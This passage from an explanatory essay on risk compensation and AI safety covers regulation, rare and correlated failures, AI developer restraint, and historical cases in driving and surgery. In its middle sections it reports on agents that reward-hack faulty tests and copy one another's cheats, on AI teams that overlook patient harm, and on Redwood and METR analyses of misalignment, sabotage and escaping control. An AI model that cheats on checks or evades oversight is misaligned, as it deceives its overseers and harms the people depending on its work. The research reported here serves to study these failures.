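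In a simple version, revenue equals the final level of safety, the creator and the specialist split revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.4, the creator can choose to add none, because the specialist must then supply the full 0.4 to stay in business. The creator's profit rises to 0.2 and the specialist's falls to 0.04, which is still better than leaving the market. Final safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

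Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this example. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the creator earns more by continuing to invest, and a moderately higher one improves safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires in every game of this form in which both companies receive a share of the revenue. In their simulation of a creator and three specialists who invest in both performance and safety, a minimum imposed only on the specialists lowered safety in two of the three specialists' fields.

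Regulating both companies can solve the problem. If the creator must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A voluntary agreement would be unreliable, because once the creator had invested its 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. With the rule, each company can trust the other to do its part. The example assumes that safer products earn more revenue, which is doubtful where customers cannot tell how safe a product is.

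### Later failures at greater power

Safety work might also make things worse by postponing a failure until AI is more powerful. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher first, so giving her chalk makes the fall worse. The argument about AI has four premises:

- A safety failure will occur. In the AI case, this means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
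- The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion. They exclude measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilisation does not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

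Reducing the chance of failure can increase expected harm if later failures are more harmful. Suppose a failure causes 1 unit of harm in the first year, this harm doubles each year, and development continues for ten years unless a failure ends it. If the chance of failure is 50 per cent a year, expected harm is 5 units. Cutting the chance to 10 per cent raises expected harm to about 45, because failures then tend to happen later, when they do much more harm. Expected harm falls to about 9 if the chance is cut to 1 per cent, and to about 1 if it is cut to 0.1 per cent. If the dangerous period lasted only three years, the cut from 50 to 10 per cent would reduce expected harm from 1.5 to 0.6.

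One reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call optimism, is that safety can improve faster than danger grows. In the example, this means getting the risk well below 1 per cent a year. They answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits how reliable it can become. Control also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas causing damage requires no precision. Even if AI's ability to protect people kept pace on average with its ability to harm them, a brief imbalance could be disastrous. These are reasons to expect difficulty, but they do not show that failure is certain.

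Another reply is to limit the damage from failures. Cappelen and colleagues think this runs into the same difficulties, and that it may also delay failures until AI is more powerful. But they accept that some measures work well both to prevent failures and to limit the damage. Similarly, handles fixed to the rock make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she does, so she may be better off even though she climbs higher.

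A third reply is to count all the failures instead of only the first. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but saving it is still right if the other attacks will happen anyway. If development continues after every failure in the ten-year example, expected harm is about 512 units at a 50 per cent yearly chance of failure and 102 at 10 per cent, so the safety measure prevents most of the harm. The climbing argument therefore depends heavily on an early disaster stopping development or setting it back. Cappelen and colleagues point out that an early failure might prompt precautions that prevent a later one, but nobody can be sure that it would.

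### Whether developers are holding back

The climbing argument applies even if developers are already moving as fast as they can, because AI still becomes more powerful over time. Trammell's result applies only if safety concerns are holding developers back. One critic replied that AI companies were not meaningfully holding back and might never do so, in which case safety work simply reduces risk. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought there was a good chance that companies would hold back once systems offered enormous benefits along with large risks. The critic added that much safety work helps companies reach a shared view of the risks. Such work could reduce danger even among cautious companies, because the least worried company would be less likely to press ahead.

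By November 2026, there was more evidence of restraint. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had paused model launches and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company also said it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

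Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Developers appear to restrain training much less than release. Lifland estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although this may be slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused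 For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply finished one stage of training and moved its computing power to the next.

Competition helps to explain why the delays in training are short. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies stated that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing companies and assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Raising the share of computing that each company uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers this chance to 54 per cent, while a common rule on speed lowers it to 4 per cent. If one company slows down alone, risk falls much less than under a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. The percentages depend on the assumed scenario, but in this model extra safety work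 still reduces risk during a race.

Companies now seem more likely to respond to better safety methods by taking more risk in releases than in training. Those with finished models they consider unsafe to release could respond quickly to a better method, whereas a company already training at nearly full speed has little room to accelerate. The November reports show that safety concerns affect releases, but not how much risk companies will accept when releases resume.

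The effect of a better method would then depend on how a company decides what to release. If it releases only systems with at most a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, it sets C at about one hundredth of S in Trammell's formula. Doubling the safety work then lets it double C while the risk stays at 1 per cent. The company gets more capability or wider use, but the risk falls only if it also tightens its limit. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and a limit on releases does not cover the risk from models that a company uses internally.

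## Rare failures and faults shared by many copies

A company that accepts at most a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe has to consider how often its system will act, because a single failure may be enough. If each action fails with probability p, independently of the others, then N actions all succeed with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a failure rate of one in a million, a million actions produce one failure on average, and the chance of at least one is 63 per cent. A system that is ten times safer lowers this chance to 10 per cent over the same million actions. But if users give the safer system a hundred times as much to do, it will fail ten times on average, and the chance of at least one failure is 99.995 per cent. To keep that chance at 1 per cent over 100 million actions, the failure rate would have to be about one in 10 billion.

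### Failures too rare for testing

No test of practical size can confirm a failure rate low enough to make failures unlikely across a large deployment. After n test runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system with that rate would have a (1 − 3/n)^n, or about 5 per cent, chance of passing every run. Ten thousand clean runs put the limit at about 3 in 10,000, and at that rate a million actions would produce about 300 failures. To be 95 per cent confident that a deployment has at least a 95 per cent chance of no failures, the tester would need about 60 times as many clean runs as the deployment has actions.

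*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would almost certainly contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

Testing a model only once on each question misses some failures, because language models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had answered 74 per cent of them harmfully at least once. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6 per cent but reached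 only 64 per cent, a difference that the single answers did not reveal. Few users would repeat a request 10,000 times, but thousands of people may send similar requests to a popular service.

### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate these risks with extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They first define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. A tester can often calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of a harmful answer, even if the model never gives that answer during the test.

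The method converts each elicitation probability P into a score, −log(−log P), and keeps the ten highest scores. It then fits a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest query in a much larger set. On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction. If the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10^−4, the exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^−2 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 10^−1 for the riskiest of 100,000. A behaviour that testers would probably never see could appear in one in ten answers to some user's query.

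Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the riskiest query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error of the extreme-value method was still about fiftyfold, so some of its misses were very large. The method also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries, which could be high even when no single query was especially risky.

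These experiments assumed that the test queries came from the same source as later queries. Schwarzer and Niekum used the method on real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. One possible cause is a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment but not in the test, because scores on common prompts may contain little information about the worst ones. Safety training does not necessarily improve the forecast, because if it lowers every score by the same factor, the forecast can remain too low by the same proportion.

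Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the models themselves to be more predictable. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and penalised the model when results on the test set poorly predicted results in the simulated deployment. In a game about keeping a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and also lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically cut the squared error about threefold.

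Angell and colleagues improved the measurements that such forecasts need. They altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for this by weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may be inaccurate for another.

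### When copies fail together

Copies of one model share the same weights, so an input that misleads one copy will tend to mislead the others. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two tasks. It is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when all tasks succeed or fail together. The expected number of failures is Np in both cases, but the variance, which measures the spread around that average, is

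N p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Without correlation, the variance is N p(1 − p). Correlation adds ρ p(1 − p) for every ordered pair of tasks, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs, so even a small ρ matters when N is large. The table applies the formula to the company that pays 20,000 invoices a month with an error rate of one in a thousand.

| Correlation (ρ) | Expected wrong payments a month | Standard deviation |
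|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 200 |
| 1 | 20 | 632 |

If failures were independent, the company would almost never make more than 40 wrong payments in a month. With a correlation of 1, it makes none in 999 months out of 1,000 and 20,000 in the remaining month. At $500 each, that month costs $10 million. The real cost may be higher, because $500 is what it costs to correct a wrong payment when there are only a few. A company that has to recover 20,000 payments at once may run out of money before it gets them back.

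Doubling the number of tasks raises the standard deviation of the number of failures by about 41 per cent if failures are independent, but nearly doubles it if they are noticeably correlated. Running more tasks therefore does not average out the risk from shared faults, which is one reason insurers limit their exposure to shared losses.

Correlation also makes a good record less informative. Three years without a wrong payment amount to 720,000 correct payments. If failures were independent, the company could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below about 4 in a million. If all the payments in a month succeed or fail together, the company has only 36 independent observations, and the chance of a month in which every payment fails could still be as high as 8 per cent.

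A second copy of a model is a weaker check than an independent reviewer because it tends to miss the same errors. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, 1 per cent of errors get past both, but if their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent do. A reviewer built on a different model may help, but only to the extent that the two models miss different errors.

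### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also fail together because they react to one another, as trading programs have done in market crashes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines one such failure, reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running the model gpt-5.6-luna.

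Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid also put agents into teams that shared a record of their members' code, marked as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. A follow-up experiment traced this rise to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In a team of 16, one accepted cheat could therefore lead to about 14 more, compared with fewer than one after honest work. Unlike the correlation in the table, this contagion raises the average number of failures as well as how much that number varies.

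Catching the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents permission but also a working method, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82 per cent did if the record had already accepted it.

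Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 per cent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

The size of these effects depends heavily on the setting. On a second problem in the same networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in any experiment and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and real tasks usually have an honest solution that passes. The results more strongly support the claim that testing agents alone can greatly underestimate a team's failure rate than any estimate of how often real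 teams cheat.

### Problems that no agent owns

A team can also fail because each agent leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model, and repeated most set-ups about 30 times.

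With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. In a test group with 28 sepsis patients, that means missing 16 or 17 more. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer could not have predicted either result from how the model behaved when working alone.

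Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own part of the program, so teams were less likely than the single agent to test the whole program on real data, notice that it would harm patients, or try to fix it. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage across models shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

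Having agents review one another's work did not reliably improve safety, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and one coder serve as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. All the models came from Anthropic, and the single agent is a debatable standard for comparison because its programs, though safer, also cost more to run. But the study shows that adding copies of a model as checkers can do less for safety than making one copy responsible for it.

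### Misalignment, scale and access

The most serious shared fault would be misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. If training has produced such a goal, every copy has it, so using more copies does little to change the chance that the fault exists but greatly increases the harm it could do. The chance that at least one model is misaligned depends more on how many models are trained separately. If each of 20 such models had an independent 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, the chance that at least one was misaligned would be 64 per cent. Misalignment that appears only in unusual situations behaves more like an ordinary rare failure and is more likely to appear as use grows.

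Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. More capable models may be more likely to become seriously misaligned without anyone noticing, because they can do more reasoning that people cannot read. Companies will also use them more, give them more access and check their work less, because doing so is productive. Finally, a more capable model is better at sabotage and at escaping control. In the formula, p, N and s may all rise together.

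Redwood Research guesses that, at a company making no special effort against hidden misalignment, AI able to triple the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 per cent chance of an AI takeover. The guess rises to 5 per cent for AI that speeds up research tenfold and to 25 per cent for AI only just able to automate it fully. Redwood Research calls these figures very uncertain, and the risk would be lower if models' reasoning stayed readable. It also expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before models have the ability and access to do great harm. A long period without disasters would therefore be weak evidence that models are aligned.

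Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that severe misalignment across all contexts was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It also acknowledged that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They did not think that Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR reported that Anthropic made no redactions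 and that the conclusions did not change.

Limited capability protects against misalignment only until developers build stronger models, after which safety would depend more on safeguards. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the separate danger from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

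## What drivers, surgeons and flood planners did with earlier safety gains

AI agents are too new to have decades of accident records, but cars, surgery and flood defences have them. These records help distinguish between two ways people may respond when an activity becomes safer, by taking less care or by doing more of it.

### Riskier driving

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts for every occupant, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20 per cent higher without these devices. To test this, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American death rates from 1947 to 1965 and projected them into the years when the rules applied. The model accounted for factors including income, speed, drinking and the share of young drivers.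 Actual deaths were about as high as projected. Fewer car occupants had died than expected, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists had, and Peltzman concluded that drivers' responses had cancelled nearly all the benefit.

If safety devices prevent a sixth of deaths, riskier driving would have to raise the remaining deaths by a fifth to leave the total unchanged, which would be a large response. Peltzman reasoned that a faster trip leaves more time to earn money. The economist David Henderson, who attended the workshop where Peltzman first presented the results, gives an example on Econlib. On a family holiday, he slowed from 65 or 70 miles an hour to 55 while his young daughter unbuckled her belt to fetch a book. Henderson adds that the theory predicts some offset but not necessarily a complete one, and that the time saved by driving faster is itself a benefit.

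Later researchers mostly rejected the size of Peltzman's result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) disputed the model's assumptions and cited data Peltzman had not considered, which showed that the standards reduced deaths. Critics also found errors in the original data, and the model predicted death rates poorly even for the period before the rules. Some of the additional deaths outside cars were among motorcyclists, at a time when Americans were buying many more motorcycles. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

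With a single national series, it is hard to separate the effects of safety rules from those of other changes in the same years. Seat-belt laws allow a better test because American states passed them at different times from December 1984 onwards. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used state records from 1983 to 1997 to examine deaths inside and outside cars separately. A belt can save a car's occupants in a crash, but it affects pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists only by changing how people drive. If belts make drivers reckless, deaths outside cars should rise with belt use.

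The effect of seat belts is hard to measure by comparing states, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. In a simple comparison, 1 per cent more belt use went with about 0.11 per cent more occupant deaths. Cohen and Einav then compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that belt laws caused. On that basis, 1 per cent more belt use cut occupant deaths by about 0.13 per cent, and deaths outside cars showed no statistically significant change. Some earlier studies that supported Peltzman probably mistook the effect of dangerous roads for an effect of belts.

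The benefit was still smaller than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 per cent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official estimate was 5,536. Riskier driving is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that cautious people are the most likely to obey a belt law, and since they crash less often, their belts save fewer lives.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5 to 9 per cent fall in occupant deaths per mile. Weaker laws, which let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, had smaller and less certain effects. In most versions of the analysis, deaths among people outside cars did not change. However, when the researchers gave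 populous states more weight, these deaths rose in three of four versions after states tightened an existing law, as Peltzman's theory predicts.

A small effect on people outside cars would be easy to miss, because only about 5,000 of them died each year in the period Cohen and Einav studied, compared with 35,000 car occupants. But the fall in occupant deaths is a net figure that already includes any belted drivers who died in additional crashes, so riskier driving by people wearing belts cannot have cancelled the benefit to occupants.

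Observers in Canada looked for riskier driving directly. When Newfoundland enforced a seat-belt law, belt use rose from 16 to 77 per cent. The observers recorded speed, following distance and two risky habits at junctions, both there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law at the time. Driving changed in similar ways in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways after the law.

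Drivers seem to respond more to devices that change how a car handles. Studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany found that drivers with anti-lock brakes tend to go faster, follow more closely and brake later. In Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed slightly more often over three years than otherwise identical taxis without them. But American motorcycle models with anti-lock brakes were 37 per cent less likely to be in a fatal crash than models without them, though the riders who chose them may also have been more careful.

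Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that this kind of selection undermines much of the field. Crash tests suggested that belts cut the risk of death by 45 per cent, but they can't show whether belted drivers take more risks, such as setting out in a snowstorm. Police reports cover real drivers, but only those who crashed, so they omit the crashes that a safety device prevented. Maheshri and Winston consider state-level comparisons more credible, though these can answer fewer questions. They also cite their own earlier work with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. AI incident collections have the same weakness as police reports if they include failures but not the number of tasks that went well.

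### Racing drivers

Motor racing avoids some of these problems. *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) points out that in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled and nobody can opt out of the safety equipment. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, analysed NASCAR races from 1972 to 1993. Drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. According to a passage from the study that appears in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010), total injuries still fell because the extra recklessness was too small to cancel the direct benefit of safer cars.

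Pope and Tollison's *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (2010) examines a rule requiring racing drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. The restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased. Spectators and pit crews, who had no restraint, faced more risk. Total harm can therefore fall even as people who did not choose the riskier behaviour become worse off.

The offset varies even among racing drivers. Over 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013, a 10 per cent improvement in driver safety led to at most 3.8 per cent more recklessness. In Formula One, *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers also responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them. Racing drivers may win by taking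 more risk, whereas ordinary motorists save a few minutes, so racing may be a better guide to companies competing to release a product first than to people using it for routine work.

For road safety as a whole, the evidence indicates that changes in driving offset part of a safety measure's direct benefit, usually less than half. If a device would cut deaths by 10 per cent with driving unchanged, the actual fall is usually between 5 and 10 per cent. The offset for seat belts is small. The main evidence for larger offsets than usual comes from early airbags, anti-lock brakes on cars and Formula One.

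### More driving

Total deaths have depended much more on how much people drive than on any change in how carefully they drive. The US Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) gives deaths and miles driven for each year. The comparison below starts in 1923, the first year with an estimate of miles driven according to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*. Since 1976 the table has included only deaths within 30 days of a crash, so earlier and later totals are not exactly comparable.

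| Period | Deaths per mile | Miles driven | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–1972 | down 79% | up 1,382% | up 211%, from 17,870 to 55,600 |
| 1972–1992 | down 60% | up 78% | down 29%, to 39,250 |
| 1992–2005 | down 17% | up 33% | up 11%, to 43,510 |
| 2005–2011 | down 24% | down 1% | down 25%, to 32,479 |
| 2011–2024 | up 8% | up 12% | up 21%, to 39,254 |

Between 1923 and 1972, driving became almost five times safer per mile, but Americans drove nearly 15 times as far, so deaths tripled. If people had driven as many miles in 1972 at the 1923 death rate, about 265,000 would have died instead of 55,600, though Americans would presumably have driven much less on roads that dangerous.

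Road deaths peaked in 1972 mainly because driving began to grow more slowly. Until then, miles driven grew by an average of 5.7 per cent a year while deaths per mile fell by 3.1 per cent. Over the next 20 years, miles grew by 2.9 per cent a year and deaths per mile fell by 4.5 per cent. Slower growth in driving accounts for about two thirds of the change in the growth rate of deaths, and faster safety improvement for the rest. If driving had kept growing at its earlier pace, deaths would have continued to rise by almost 1 per cent a year despite the faster safety improvement.

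One reason for the slowdown is that the United States was running out of new drivers. In 1949 it had about three registered vehicles for every four licensed drivers. By 1972 it had one for each driver, and a person can drive only one car at a time. Self-driving cars could loosen this limit by freeing the driver's time.

Road deaths rose again between 1992 and 2005, as deaths per mile fell by 17 per cent but miles driven grew by 33 per cent. A 20 per cent increase in driving is enough to cancel a 17 per cent fall in the rate. At 2.2 per cent growth a year, roughly the pace in that period, driving increases by that much in a little over eight years.

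Three shocks separate the amount of driving from its danger more clearly. During wartime petrol rationing, from 1941 to 1943, miles driven fell by 38 per cent and deaths by 40 per cent, so nearly all of the fall in deaths came from less driving. During the oil crisis, between 1973 and 1974, miles fell by only 2 per cent but deaths fell by 16 per cent. Congress had imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel, and people were driving more slowly. In 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, miles fell by 11 per cent, but the death rate per mile rose by 21 per cent and deaths rose by 7 per cent.

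Small changes in the death rate or in miles driven can still move total road deaths in either direction. According to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), deaths per mile were 4 per cent lower in 2025 than in 2015, but people drove 7 per cent more, so deaths were 3 per cent higher. But NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) that deaths fell by 2.5 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, to 16,750, even though miles driven rose by 0.8 per cent.

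None of this shows that safer cars caused the growth in driving. Incomes rose, cars became cheaper, governments built highways and people moved to suburbs, so Americans would have driven much more even if deaths per mile had stayed the same. The long rise in deaths up to 1972 happened because driving grew faster than deaths per mile fell.

### Gallbladder surgery

In surgery, a new method can itself bring in more patients. Surgeons used to remove a gallbladder through a large cut in the abdomen. From 1989, American surgeons rapidly adopted laparoscopic surgery, which uses a camera and instruments passed through several small cuts. Steiner and colleagues measured the effect in *Surgical rates and operative mortality for open and laparoscopic cholecystectomy in Maryland* (1994), using discharge records from all 54 of the state's acute care hospitals. (Cholecystectomy is the removal of the gallbladder.)

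Deaths per operation fell by a third, from 0.84 per cent in 1989 to 0.56 per cent in 1992. Meanwhile the number of operations per 1,000 residents rose by 28 per cent, from 1.69 in 1987–1989 to 2.17 in 1992. The study reports no significant change in the total number of deaths. Multiplying the changes gives

1.28 × (0.56 ÷ 0.84) = 0.85

The growth in operations thus offset more than half of the expected saving, but deaths relative to population should still have fallen by about 15 per cent. Operations would have had to rise by 50 per cent to cancel the fall in mortality per operation.

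This smaller fall is hard to detect in one state. Maryland had just under five million residents, so the rates imply about 70 deaths a year before the change and 60 after it. Chance alone could easily move either figure by about eight. "No significant change" is therefore weak evidence that the total stayed the same, because the numbers are too small to distinguish a 15 per cent fall from no fall.

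The fall in mortality may also partly reflect a change in the patients. Those who had laparoscopic surgery tended to be younger and were less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder. Adding healthier patients lowers the average death rate even if surgery becomes no safer for anyone. For example, if surgeons perform 1,000 operations at the old death rate of 0.84 per cent and add 280 on healthy patients, of whom one in a thousand dies, the average falls to 0.68 per cent. That is more than half of the fall that Maryland recorded, yet the expected number of deaths rises slightly. The real gain in safety was probably larger than this example implies. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were still 78 per cent lower with laparoscopic surgery than with open surgery, although no adjustment can capture every difference in health.

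The same thing can happen with AI. If a company adds thousands of easy tasks to an agent's workload, the agent's average failure rate will fall even if it is no better at any particular task. To show that the agent had improved, the company would need to compare failure rates on tasks of similar difficulty.

Gallbladder operations in Ontario's hospitals also surged, rising by 30 per cent between 1989–90 and 1993–94. The share that surgeons performed laparoscopically went from 1 per cent in 1990–91 to 86 per cent three years later. Most of the growth came from planned operations, which rose by 48 per cent, and patients with long-standing gallstone disease accounted for much of it. The death rate did not change significantly. But the share of operations that injured the bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine, tripled from 0.3 to 0.9 per cent. With 30 per cent more operations,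 the total number of these injuries nearly quadrupled. After adjustment for the mix of patients, the odds of at least one complication also rose by 90 per cent.

In Ontario, the death rate held steady while the injury rate rose, so a hospital that tracked only deaths would have missed the problem. Surgeons were still learning the new technique, which probably explains part of the increase.

Patients had good reasons to choose the operation anyway. The average hospital stay in Ontario fell from 7.5 days to 2.6, after adjustment for the mix of patients. In the full-price model, most of the fall in full price was in c, the burden on patients even if nothing goes wrong. Many of the additional patients had been living with painful gallstones because the old operation was not worth a week in hospital to them.

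### CT scans

Computed tomography (CT) combines many X-ray images into a detailed picture of the inside of the body, and the radiation slightly raises the patient's risk of cancer later in life. Scanner makers have learned to produce the same picture with less radiation, but doctors have ordered more scans. Americans had about 30 per cent more CT examinations in 2023 than in 2007. To keep the total dose constant, the average dose per examination would have had to fall by 23 per cent.

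It is unclear whether the dose fell that far. Hospitals use widely different doses for the same kind of examination, and scanning a patient more than once in a session multiplies the dose. A better scanner therefore lowers the dose only if staff change its settings and avoid unnecessary repeats.

Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* that the 93 million CT examinations of 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or roughly one for every 900 examinations. The risk per examination was higher for children, but adults accounted for about nine tenths of the projected cancers because they had far more scans. If doctors kept scanning at this rate, CT could eventually account for about 5 per cent of new cancer diagnoses.

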